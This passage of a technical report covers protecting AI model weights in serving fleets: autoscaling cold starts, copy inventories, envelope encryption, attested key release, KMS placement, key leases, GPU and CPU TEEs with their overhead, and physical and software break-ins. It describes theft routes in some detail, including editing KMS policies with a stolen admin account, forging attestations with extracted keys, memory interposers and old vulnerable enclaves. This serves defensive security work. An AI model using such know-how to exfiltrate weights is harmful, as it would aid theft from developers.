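Demand for a model changes through the day, so operators use autoscaling, which adds and removes replicas automatically. *PhOSv1* (2026) describes how, when load rises, the scheduler picks idle GPUs, starts the serving program on their hosts and loads the weights, a process engineers call a cold start. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for more than 400 billion. A model that is already running typically begins its answer in under a second.

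Cold starts also follow crashes, configuration changes and software updates, so hosts reload weights far more often than developers release models. Farias and Sammons write that Runway deploys software dozens of times a day, often without changing any weights. Runway's peer-to-peer system replaces 347 TB of downloads a day.

Slow model startup gives operators a reason to keep weights loaded where they might need them. H Company's largest models once took up to 27 minutes to start, so the company kept GPUs running "just in case". *WarmServe* (2025) loads models onto idle GPUs before demand arrives, and *Tangram* (2025) leaves the weights of inactive models in GPU memory in case another request for them arrives. Both use spare GPU capacity to hold extra plaintext copies of the weights.

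Suppose an operator needs 60 additional hosts for four hours a day. If the hosts load the weights only when needed, they hold copies for a total of 240 host-hours a day, compared with 1,440 if they keep the weights loaded all day. These spare copies add the most risk when they sit in a standby region or with a second operator that rarely serves traffic.

Part of the delay comes from startup work other than moving weights. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports cold starts of 57 to 85 seconds for models with 1 to 14 billion weights, of which loading the weights took only 5–11%. Much of the remaining time was spent compiling the model into efficient GPU code and working out how much memory it would need. For one 7-billion-weight model, reusing 34 megabytes of compiled code saved 27 seconds. An operator can keep such small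 files on every host without also keeping the weights there.

*Tangram* found that loading weights was the main bottleneck, but its prototype had already shortened the other stages. The bottleneck also depends on model size. For H Company's 397-billion-weight model, fetching the weights originally took nearly 11 of the 27 minutes of start-up. Reusing compiled code would therefore help a frontier model less than a small one. However, NVIDIA reports that compilation can take several minutes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and accounts for most of its start-up time once the weights load quickly.

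Kim and colleagues also propose keeping one copy of the weights in a pool of memory that every server in a cluster can read directly. With the compiled code shared and other preparation done in advance, cold starts fell to between 11 and 21 seconds on two test servers with an emulated pool. Such a pool could replace many copies in host memory, but an intruder on any connected server might be able to read every model in it, so the pool would need separate permissions for each model.

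### Rollout, rollback and retirement

Developers usually replace a model in stages. They load the new version onto a small share of hosts, compare its errors and answers with the old version's, and then gradually increase the share. Both versions stay in storage during the rollout, and developers normally keep the old one for some time afterwards so they can roll back if a fault appears. If 1,000 hosts each keep both versions on disk, the fleet has 2,000 disk copies.

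Fast distribution makes most of these rollback copies unnecessary. A region of 100 hosts could reload the old version from one regional copy in about nine minutes, plus the time to restart the serving software. The developer still has to keep the regional copy, because hosts that have switched to the new version can no longer supply the old one. A developer that cannot accept that much disruption could keep a few hosts running the old version until the rollback period ends.

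When an operator retires a model, it should remove the copies in roughly the reverse order of their creation. The operator stops sending requests to the model, unloads it from the accelerators, clears the host caches, and deletes the regional and central copies that nobody needs. Deleting a file often removes only its directory entry and leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites it. Storage services may also keep earlier versions and backups. If the files were encrypted, destroying the key makes all those copies unreadable at once, but does not affect plaintext in memory or files already decrypted.

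Automatic deletion misses some copies. A host that is offline when the deletion order goes out may return weeks later with the old weights on its disk, and a failed drive may leave the building for repair with its data intact. The operator needs to check returning hosts before they rejoin the fleet and erase or destroy drives before they leave the building.

### Keeping track of every copy

To delete every copy of a model's weights, the developer has to know where each one is stored. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for an internal registry of all devices and locations that store the parameters of unreleased models, and for measures to prevent copying to unmanaged devices.

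A useful entry for each copy of the weights would record the model version and format, the host or storage account, the operator, who can read the copy, its source, and when it should expire. Proof of deletion would close the entry. Temporary copies in memory exist too briefly for people to record by hand, so the loading software would have to create and close those entries.

The directories that peer-to-peer systems use to find sources are a starting point for an inventory of weight copies, but they cannot replace it. Runway's directory lists workers that have loaded the weights. A listed worker may have crashed since, so the software checks that it is still running before each transfer. This kind of directory also does not need to list backups, disk caches or the drives of dead hosts.

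Comparing the inventory with other records can reveal unregistered copies. If every host downloads from central storage, and the storage log lists 1,010 complete downloads for 1,000 registered hosts, someone has to account for the other ten. With peer-to-peer distribution, the log may list only one download per region. The system that authorizes transfers between hosts must then log each one, because when a machine reads the weights directly from another host's memory, that host may have no record of the copy.

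## Encrypting weights and releasing keys only to verified machines

An inventory records where a developer's copies of the weights are but doesn't stop anyone from reading them. Encryption can make every copy outside the running hosts useless to a thief who lacks the key. The developer then guards a much smaller secret, typically a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights, but still has to get that key to thousands of hosts without letting anyone else obtain it.

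### Two layers of keys

The common method is envelope encryption. Software encrypts the weights with a random data key. A key management service (KMS) then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key that never leaves the service. The wrapped data key can be stored beside the encrypted weights in ordinary storage, because neither can be decrypted without the KMS. To use the weights, a host sends the wrapped key to the KMS, receives the data key and decrypts the weights itself.

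The KMS handles only a few dozen bytes per request, however large the model is. The developer can also replace the second key by rewrapping the data key, without re-encrypting the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a KMS, a thief needs permission under the service's policy rather than knowledge of a key. Anyone who can edit that policy therefore becomes a target.

### CryptoTensors and the cost of decryption

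Zhu and colleagues built envelope encryption into CryptoTensors, an extension of the safetensors file format. It encrypts each tensor with its own random data key and wraps all the data keys with one master key. The file also contains the key service's address and the conditions for releasing the master key. A digital signature protects the header from tampering. The header stays readable so that existing software can find each tensor, but this leaves much of the model's architecture exposed.

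Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. In the serving program vLLM, encrypted models took 6 to 20 times as long to load. The 32-billion-weight model took 112 seconds instead of 7.6. Once loaded, it ran at almost the same speed as the unencrypted version, because the software decrypts the weights only once. Encryption added just 178 kilobytes to that model's files.

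These ratios probably overstate how much encryption slows loading. The test server kept its files on a hard disk, which cannot deliver 65 GB in 7.6 seconds, so the unencrypted files were almost certainly in main memory. A host that downloads its weights would wait longer for data with or without encryption. The prototype also spent most of its time copying data between buffers. Loading one tensor of about 300 MB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055 seconds. At that speed, decrypting 1 TB would take just under three minutes in a single stream, and less if split across several processor cores.

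CryptoTensors protects only the file. The loading software keeps the decrypted tensors in ordinary memory unless the developer runs it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is trustworthy. The host and the key service therefore need separate protection.

### From startup to decrypted weights

A KMS should release a data key only to a host that can prove what software it is running. The host proves this with an attestation, a statement that its hardware signs and another system can check. The steps below come from the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, except for the random number in step 4, which comes from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

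1. The developer lists the measurements of approved software in the KMS policy. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the software changes.
2. The host starts up. Each stage of its software hashes the next stage before running it and adds the result to a register in a security chip. The register's new value is H(old value ‖ new measurement), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two inputs. Later software therefore cannot erase the record of an earlier stage.
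3. The loader, the program that will decrypt the weights, starts inside the TEE and creates a fresh pair of keys. The private key stays inside, and the loader can give the public key to anyone.
4. The KMS sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The hardware signs a document that contains the nonce, the measurements and the public key.
5. The KMS checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with its policy.
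6. The loader sends the wrapped data key. The KMS unwraps it, encrypts it to the loader's public key and sends it back.
7. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

All these messages pass through ordinary software on the host, which an intruder or a dishonest operator may control. If the hardware did not sign the public key, that software could substitute its own and read the data key. The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old attestation, such as one from a session whose private key has since leaked.

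The GPU will hold the weights, so checking the CPU isn't enough, and NVIDIA's verifier also requires evidence from the GPU. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state. The CPU still has to be checked because, according to Intel, a GPU's protected mode relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and manage the traffic between them. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that a key service release secrets only if every component in the attestation passes and the verifier has confirmed that they belong together. On a host with eight GPUs in its attestation, a single failed check would block the key's release.

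Frequent software updates make such checks harder to run. If the whole serving program were part of the measurement, a company that deploys dozens of times a day, as Runway does, would have to approve new measurements just as often. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that avoids this. A small loader runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. Most of the serving software stays outside that virtual machine and can change freely. The loader runs only accelerator programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build server has signed. Anthropic described the work as early research and still relied on its compute providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines.

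### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS. All three can use the same release protocol, but the people and systems that can override it differ from place to place.

| Location of the KMS | Main advantage | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's KMS, in the model owner's account | Often has built-in support for checking TEEs | A stolen administrator account, or the cloud company itself, can permit decryption |
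| A machine that the model owner controls, possibly in another cloud | Administrators of the serving cloud cannot edit its policy | The owner may build it badly, check attestations incorrectly or fail to secure its connection over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE, beside the loader | The key never leaves the TEE | A flaw in the TEE or the KMS code can expose the key, and a restart can erase it |

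A cloud company's key management service (KMS) can fail to protect the weights if someone steals an administrator account. Suppose a developer keeps its encrypted weights in Amazon's S3 storage and its key in Amazon's KMS, with a policy that allows only an attested loader to decrypt them. A thief who takes over an administrator account can find the encrypted files, look up which KMS key protects them, and edit the policy to add their own account. The KMS then unwraps the data key for the thief, who can decrypt the weights on any computer without breaking the encryption, forging an attestation or entering a trusted execution environment (TEE).

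The KMS would log the policy change and the decryption, but an alarm might come too late to stop a transfer that takes only minutes. Requiring a second person to approve policy changes would stop a thief with one stolen account. Denying key administrators access to the stored files would also help, as long as no single account can restore its own access.

Running the KMS on the owner's own machine prevents a thief who holds only the cloud account from editing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the protection when they say this eliminates the risk, because a thief who takes over the KMS machine, or an account that administers it, can still change the policy.

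Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require the KMS to run inside the TEE. They report that RAND asks for a TEE with protection against physical attack, a weight encryption key that the TEE generates and stores itself, and audited, signed code. This design helps against the attackers expected at those levels. A state agency may be able to recruit an administrator or pressure a cloud company, but neither the administrator nor the company could simply read a key that exists only inside the TEE.

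Some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so the KMS would have to run continuously and hold the key in encrypted memory. If every machine holding the key lost power, the encrypted weights would become unreadable. The developer could then lose the model entirely if it had also destroyed the plaintext weights after encryption, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for the most dangerous models. Several TEEs at different sites could reduce this risk by verifying each other and sharing the key. The developer would also need a way to move the key to new versions of the KMS code, and anyone who can approve a new version could extract the key.

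For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a host needs to decrypt the weights. A KMS online for two hours a month is reachable about 0.3% of the time. Keeping the KMS offline suits a model that runs for weeks on a fixed set of hosts, but not a fleet with autoscaling, where every new replica needs a key.

### Checking the loader

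Attestation proves which software is running but doesn't prove that the software is safe. If the loader contains code that sends the weights to a thief, and the developer has approved its measurement, the KMS will release the key to it. So someone has to read the source code and confirm that the compiled program matches it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party that a leak could harm to be able to audit the source code. If the model owner and the infrastructure operator share the code, the owner can look for flaws that could leak the weights, and the operator can look for flaws that could leak its customers' conversations. Publishing the code lets users check it too. This need not reveal any secrets, because the weights and keys arrive only after the loader has started.

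An audit of the source code is of little use if someone alters the program during the build. A reproducible build always produces the same file from the same source code, so one party can publish the loader and the others can check it by building it independently and comparing the results. The compiler, the container builder and the tool that packages the final TEE image must all be reproducible, since a timestamp or a different tool version in any of them can change the file's hash.

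Without reproducible builds, auditors can compare the program with its source code using binary analysis tools, or rely on a version that an independent group has built and checked. The build machines are also an attractive target. At the 2016 Black Hat conference, researchers showed that tools for building programs for Intel's SGX, an early TEE, were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced the tools and inserted malicious code into every program built with them. Independent builds would expose such a change unless all the builders used the same compromised tools.

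NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less demanding. It says the parties can usually agree on signed files, measurements, network rules and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's source code, and it leaves source review and reproducible builds to high-assurance deployments. In NVIDIA's design, the model's owner builds the software that decrypts the weights, so the owner has little reason to fear that the software was built to leak them. The customer has more reason to ask for an audit, because its data enters the same software. If a cloud company builds the software instead, the model owner needs that audit to protect its weights.

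### NVIDIA's architecture for customers' premises

The *Introduction* to NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture presents the design as a way for frontier developers to install models in customers' own data centers, so that customers would keep their data in-house and depend less on metered API access.

The model's owner prepares an encrypted virtual machine image and encrypted weights, then sets the policy for releasing the key. The customer starts the image on approved hardware. After the CPU and GPU pass attestation, the KMS sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and starts accepting requests. The customer's administrators can shut the machine down, but the design is meant to prevent them from reading its memory.

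NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses one software product from the security company Fortanix to check attestations and another to store and release keys. NVIDIA reports a validated setup on Dell servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs each. Each server has about 760 gibibytes (816 GB) of GPU memory, which is too little for the illustrative 1 TB model. NVIDIA also lists the H200 and B200, which have more memory, as supported platforms. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, use the underlying confidential computing technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

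NVIDIA's design has more code inside the protected area than Anthropic's, which uses a small loader. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* places the entire inference program and the virtual machine's operating system there. A flaw in any of that code could expose the weights, and NVIDIA says the design doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code.

NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, side channels and a compromised key-release administrator. Excluding physical attacks matters more here than in a developer's own data center, because the customer has the hardware and can keep others out of the room. The next section covers how such attacks defeat TEEs.

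The location of the KMS is another weak point. In NVIDIA's workflow, the model's owner controls the key policy but loads it and the keys into a KMS on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that software rules alone are not enough when another party controls the KMS machine. Keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, would make them harder for the customer to extract. An owner that wants more control could run the KMS elsewhere, but the system would then need an outside connection every time it started.

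### Separate keys for regions and model versions

A developer has to encrypt each region's copy of a model with its own data key, because anyone who obtained a shared key could open a copy from any region. Wrapping a shared key separately for each region doesn't prevent this, since every region still unwraps the same key. Encrypting each copy would take about three minutes per terabyte at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured.

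Regional keys have a limited effect on secrecy because every region has the same weights, so a thief needs only one region's key and the matching encrypted copy. They mainly help the developer cut off one region without interrupting the others and trace a leaked key to its region. Separate keys for each model version do more to limit the loss, because a stolen key for an old model won't decrypt a newer one. Using a separate key for each version in each region requires few keys. Ten regions with three versions each need only 30 data keys.

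Large models can also exceed a cipher's limits, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is more likely with weights than with most data. AES-GCM, the cipher in Zhu and colleagues' tests, can safely encrypt at most about 64 gibibytes in one operation, so software must split a 1 TB model into at least 15 pieces. Encrypting each tensor separately normally makes the pieces small enough.

Peer-to-peer loading can bypass the KMS. If a new host copies plaintext weights from another host's accelerators, it doesn't need a key, so the KMS never checks its software. Hosts should either exchange encrypted files and each get the key from the KMS, or verify each other's attestations before transferring plaintext.

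### How long a host may keep its permission

A key lease limits how long a host may use a key, and the host must pass attestation again to renew it. A longer lease lets the fleet keep running when the KMS fails, but makes the developer wait longer to withdraw permission.

Suppose every host renews its lease halfway through. When the KMS fails, each host has at least half its lease left. If the developer revokes permission just after a renewal, the host can continue for the full lease. The table applies this to a fleet of 10,000 hosts.

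| Lease | Outage that every running host survives | Longest wait for revocation | Renewals per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 1,333 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 333 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 14 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 2 |

These lease lengths are illustrative, and developers have not published theirs. The closest documented practice is at Fortanix. Its software issues a short-lived certificate after a successful attestation, and can check the host's region and customer before issuing it. An operator that keeps its KMS offline needs leases longer than the gaps between connections.

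Even a long lease doesn't help a host that has to start during a KMS outage. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires a workload to "fail closed" when the KMS is unavailable, which means it must not run without authorization. If 1% of 10,000 hosts restart each day, a 12-hour outage would take about 50 out of service. The capacity shortage would be much greater if a power failure restarted a whole region, or if demand rose and autoscaling could not add replicas. A backup KMS reduces this risk but adds another place where an attacker might obtain the key.

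A lease works only if something on the host enforces it. Once the weights are in accelerator memory, the host no longer needs the key, so disabling the key at the KMS has no immediate effect. In NVIDIA's test for a disabled key, decryption should fail at boot or startup. To stop a running replica, the trusted loader must erase the weights when the lease expires, and it needs a clock that the host's administrator cannot turn back. The developer can also send the host a command to stop, but an intruder can block that command, whereas a lease expires without one.

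### What revocation cannot undo

Developers may need to revoke a software version as well as a host. If they find a flaw in an old loader but leave its measurement in the KMS policy, an attacker can start that loader, pass attestation and use the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". In a fleet with ten regional key services, developers must remove the old measurement from all ten.

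Changing the key or letting a lease expire does not protect weights that a thief has already copied in plaintext. Even a 15-minute lease would probably be too long to interrupt a theft, because an intruder with a 10-gigabit link could copy 1 TB before it expired. Short leases are better suited to problems that develop more slowly, such as a newly discovered flaw or a host that has left the fleet.

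A leaked data key is almost as serious. If the thief also has the encrypted file, replacing the key that wraps the data key won't stop the thief from decrypting it. The developer can re-encrypt its own copies with a new data key and delete the old files, but the thief's copy will still open with the old key.

Someone who steals only the encrypted weights can keep them and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. A future quantum computer would threaten AES-256 less than the public-key encryption that protects the data key on its way to a host. An attacker who had recorded both the encrypted weights and that key exchange might then be able to recover the model, unless the exchange had used quantum-resistant encryption.

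## Protecting weights in memory while the model runs

Once a host has the data key, it decrypts the weights and keeps them readable in memory for as long as the model runs. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor can read that memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. CPUs have had TEEs for years, but the weights are in accelerators most of the time, and the protection there is newer and varies by manufacturer.

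### How a TEE works on a CPU

A hypervisor gives each virtual machine its memory and can normally read all of it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes two hardware features that change this. Access rules in the processor keep other software out of the protected area. The processor also encrypts data it sends to the memory modules and decrypts data it reads back, using a key that no software can read. The hypervisor can still shut down the virtual machine and allocate memory to it, but can read only ciphertext. The data is in plaintext inside the processor, where programs compute with it.

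Intel's SGX protects a single program, which developers had to write specially for it and fit into a small amount of memory. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing serving software runs almost unchanged. But all the software inside such a confidential virtual machine can read the plaintext.

A TEE also disables debugging tools that would let an administrator pause a program and inspect its data. However, the hypervisor can still observe which parts of memory the virtual machine uses and when.

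### Extending the TEE to accelerators

A CPU cannot protect data in an accelerator's own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The accelerator can have its own TEE, or the operator can attach an ordinary accelerator to a protected virtual machine and block all other access to the accelerator.

The most private version of the first solution gives the decryption key only to the accelerator. The CPU passes along ciphertext that it cannot read, so the host needs no TEE. NVIDIA's GPUs, by contrast, need a TEE on the CPU as well. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how data travels between the CPU and GPU.

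1. The GPU's driver, which runs in the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which produces a shared secret even if someone is listening.
2. The loader decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine.
3. The driver encrypts them again with the session key and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected memory that the GPU can reach.
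4. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into its own memory.

Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker resends. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port. Technicians who manage the server remotely can see only basic information about the GPU's health.

The bounce buffer adds copying. Two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, let the GPU exchange data directly with the virtual machine while hardware encrypts the link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must support the standards. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this in August 2025 as a future option for Blackwell GPUs.

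The attached design suits accelerators without a TEE. Anthropic's small loader works in a similar way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because the data crosses the link to the accelerator unencrypted.

| Design | Weights in the host's memory | Weights on the link to the accelerator | Weights in the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |
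| Only the accelerator has the key | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Plaintext |
| TEEs on the CPU and GPU (NVIDIA) | Ciphertext in the memory modules, plaintext inside the CPU | Ciphertext | Plaintext |
| Accelerator attached to a protected virtual machine | Ciphertext in the memory modules, plaintext inside the CPU | Plaintext | Plaintext |

Published accounts disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. *Mind the Trust Gap*, a 2025 Stanford University article by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes everything on a confidential H100 as encrypted. Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA's GPUs restrict who can read the memory but store the weights in plaintext, because encrypting them would slow every pass through the model. The difference matters only if an attacker can get past the access controls, for example by probing the hardware. A developer should assume the weights are in plaintext.

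### Links between accelerators

When a model is split across several GPUs, the GPUs exchange data for every token. With tensor parallelism, this data consists of intermediate results. Weights cross the same links when one GPU copies them from another, as in peer-to-peer loading, or fetches missing blocks during inference, as in DWDP.

NVIDIA's GPUs communicate over a fast connection called NVLink, and each recent generation has protected more of it.

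| Generation | Largest group of GPUs in one TEE | Traffic between those GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 | Encrypted |

On Hopper, all eight GPUs belong to the same virtual machine, so another customer's software should have no access to the links between them. Someone who could tap the hardware might still read the traffic.

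A manufacturer may document a feature before customers can use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 paper included the encrypted eight-GPU mode for Blackwell, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month (2025) listed the B200 only in single-GPU mode. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had tested the mode on eight B200s (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

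Rubin extends the boundary to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts all connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the system is in full production. The previous generation's 72-GPU racks may also get some protection. Super Protocol (2026), which sells confidential computing services, dates the announcement of a "bare metal" confidential mode for those racks to October 21, 2026. In that mode, the customer has to build and secure the host's operating system and all other software.

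The size of the protected group determines whether a replica fits inside it. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, enough for the illustrative 1 TB model, but on H100s the model needs two hosts. Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's protection does not cover the ordinary network between hosts or racks, so the serving software has to encrypt that traffic.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need a separate assessment. Gloria Z notes that Google mentions protected TPU enclaves in its design for private AI services. Trainium servers use Amazon's Nitro System, dedicated hardware that isolates virtual machines and is designed to exclude Amazon's own operators. This protection surrounds the accelerator, as in the attached design. Neither description specifies which links carry plaintext weights, so a developer that serves a model on these chips has to find out from Google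 or Amazon.

### How much the protection slows a model

GPUs do arithmetic as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same server with the protection on and off and traced nearly all the slowdown to communication.

Confidential mode slows inference partly because the CPU takes longer to send commands to the GPU. Issuing a command took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test program that processed eight sequences at once and issued about 181 commands for each new token, the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the commands in advance so that the GPU could replay them as one unit, called a CUDA graph, the slowdown fell from 141% to 4%.

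The other cost comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Using fewer GPUs for each replica reduces that traffic, provided the model still fits.

The table gives results for serving real models. Biderman and colleagues measured requests per second, and the other figures are for tokens per second.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Mostly generating answers | About 1.5% |
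| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 | Mostly generating answers | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 4 to 256 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5 | 4 to 256 requests at once; 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 32 billion weights | Average over batches of 1 to 128; 256 tokens in, 48 out | 0.3% |
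| Biderman and colleagues | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 3 billion weights | Same | 22% |

The NVIDIA figures come from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Only two of the fourteen settings in its results reached 98%, although the worst reached 92.5%.

Small models lose more performance because the fixed overhead of each command is a larger share of their short computing time. The effect of batch size is less clear. In NVIDIA's tests with shorter prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128, then fell to 4.6% with 256. The tests with longer prompts showed no steady trend. Biderman and colleagues found much larger losses in batches of 32 or more, so an average across batch sizes can be lower than the loss at the load a developer expects.

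Software settings can affect the slowdown from confidential mode more than hardware does. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, an unmodified version of the serving program SGLang lost 35–39% of its performance on one GPU because confidential mode forced it to wait for each token to return to the CPU. With CUDA graphs and software fixes, the loss was under 1%.

Jain and colleagues cite a slowdown of roughly 10–20% from studies published in 2024 and 2025. Those figures are now mostly out of date for a well-configured Blackwell system. The newer results for large models come from companies that promote confidential computing, and the models have less than half as many weights as the illustrative trillion-weight model. Developers can still reasonably plan for a loss of a few percent on Blackwell, subject to testing on their own model, but Rubin needs to be measured separately.

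Confidential mode slows loading more noticeably. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second from the CPU to each B200, because a single CPU core encrypts the data for each GPU. Adding threads did not help. At that speed, eight GPUs working in parallel would take about 12.5 seconds to load a 1 TB model. One of FlashBoot's 217 GB parts would take about 22 seconds, compared with the 2.1 seconds Zhu and colleagues reported on different hardware without this encryption.

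Confidential mode also makes performance problems harder to diagnose. NVIDIA disables detailed performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a development mode that turns the counters back on. A KMS should therefore not release production keys to a GPU in development mode.

### Physical attacks

Memory encryption protects data from someone who removes a memory module and tries to read it, but it is weaker against someone who can tap a running server. CPUs with TDX or SEV-SNP do not add a fresh random value each time they encrypt data for memory, because storing those values would take space and time. The same data at the same address therefore produces the same ciphertext.

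University researchers exploited weaknesses of this kind in three attacks in 2025, each using an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. WireTap recorded traffic to DDR4 memory and recovered the key that an SGX machine used to sign attestations. Battering RAM used an interposer built for about $50 to secretly redirect memory addresses, and defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors. TEE.fail extended the recording method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and extracted secrets from systems with TDX and SEV-SNP.

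Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks were outside the threat models for these products. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but also list preventing leaks through interposers on memory connections as a goal. The 2025 researchers used such an interposer. Academic designs often exclude physical attacks too. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes excluding physical and side-channel attacks as standard practice for confidential virtual machines.

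A stolen attestation key is especially dangerous to a serving fleet because a thief could run altered loading software on an unprotected machine, sign a false statement that the software is the approved version, and ask the KMS for the data key. TEE.fail showed that such forgeries also undermine checks on NVIDIA's GPUs, whose protection depends on the CPU's TEE.

If the KMS accepts any genuine processor of the right type, the thief can buy a server and extract its attestation key without entering a data center. A developer can block this route by registering the identity of every processor in the fleet and refusing keys to all others. The thief then has to tamper with a registered machine.

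The TEE's protection therefore depends partly on physical security. Installing an interposer requires opening the server and reseating its memory, so operators can treat an unexplained shutdown or an opened case as a reason to withdraw the host's permission and inspect it. These checks offer little protection when the server is on the premises of a customer who wants the weights. At SL4 and above, RAND calls for TEEs that resist physical attack, and the 2025 attacks showed that TDX and SEV-SNP cannot meet that requirement by themselves.

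The weights are harder to tap in the GPU's memory than in the CPU's, because the GPU's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, with no socket between them for an interposer. However, a thief may not need to tap the GPU, because the data key passes through the CPU's memory and can be used to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights on another machine.

### Break-ins through software inside the TEE

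A TEE treats all the software inside it as trusted, including any part an attacker takes over. On November 8, 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang on a server at NEAR AI, which sells access to open models running in TEEs. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that the flaw let the intruder run code on the server, where they could have observed users' requests, including those in confidential mode.

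The intruder then reached other NEAR AI systems. They downloaded account details for about 100 users and gained access to the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that ran outside TEEs. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed stored conversations from its private chat service. It replaced the exposed credentials, fixed the flaw on all its inference servers and reported it to the SGLang project.

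Attestation would not normally detect this kind of attack, because the machine had started the intended software. NEAR AI also publishes the code for its confidential service so that anyone can check it, but the flaw still reached production.

NEAR AI's models are openly available, so an intruder has little reason to steal their weights, and its TEEs mainly protect users' data. At a closed developer, the same flaw could give an intruder control of a program that has plaintext weights in its memory. Outbound limits and monitoring would then determine whether the intruder could copy out a terabyte of weights.

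A service can also protect conversations in a TEE while leaving the weights outside it. In Huang and colleagues' Talaria system, a confidential virtual machine handles the user's text, while ordinary GPUs do the calculations that involve weights. The cloud company owns the model, so the aim is to keep the weights from the user, not from the company.

Putting less software inside the TEE would reduce the risk. NVIDIA's on-premises architecture runs the whole inference program inside the TEE, so a flaw like the one at NEAR AI could expose the weights. With Anthropic's small loader, an intruder who took over the serving software outside the TEE should not be able to read the weights directly, but could still attack the loader or misuse a signed program.

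Developers also have to trust software they cannot inspect. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), found that the driver's kernel module was the only open-source part of NVIDIA's confidential computing system, so they had to infer how some of the other components worked. They reported to NVIDIA the security weaknesses they found, but a model owner cannot independently rule out other weaknesses in the closed firmware.

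### CloakLM and the layout of weights

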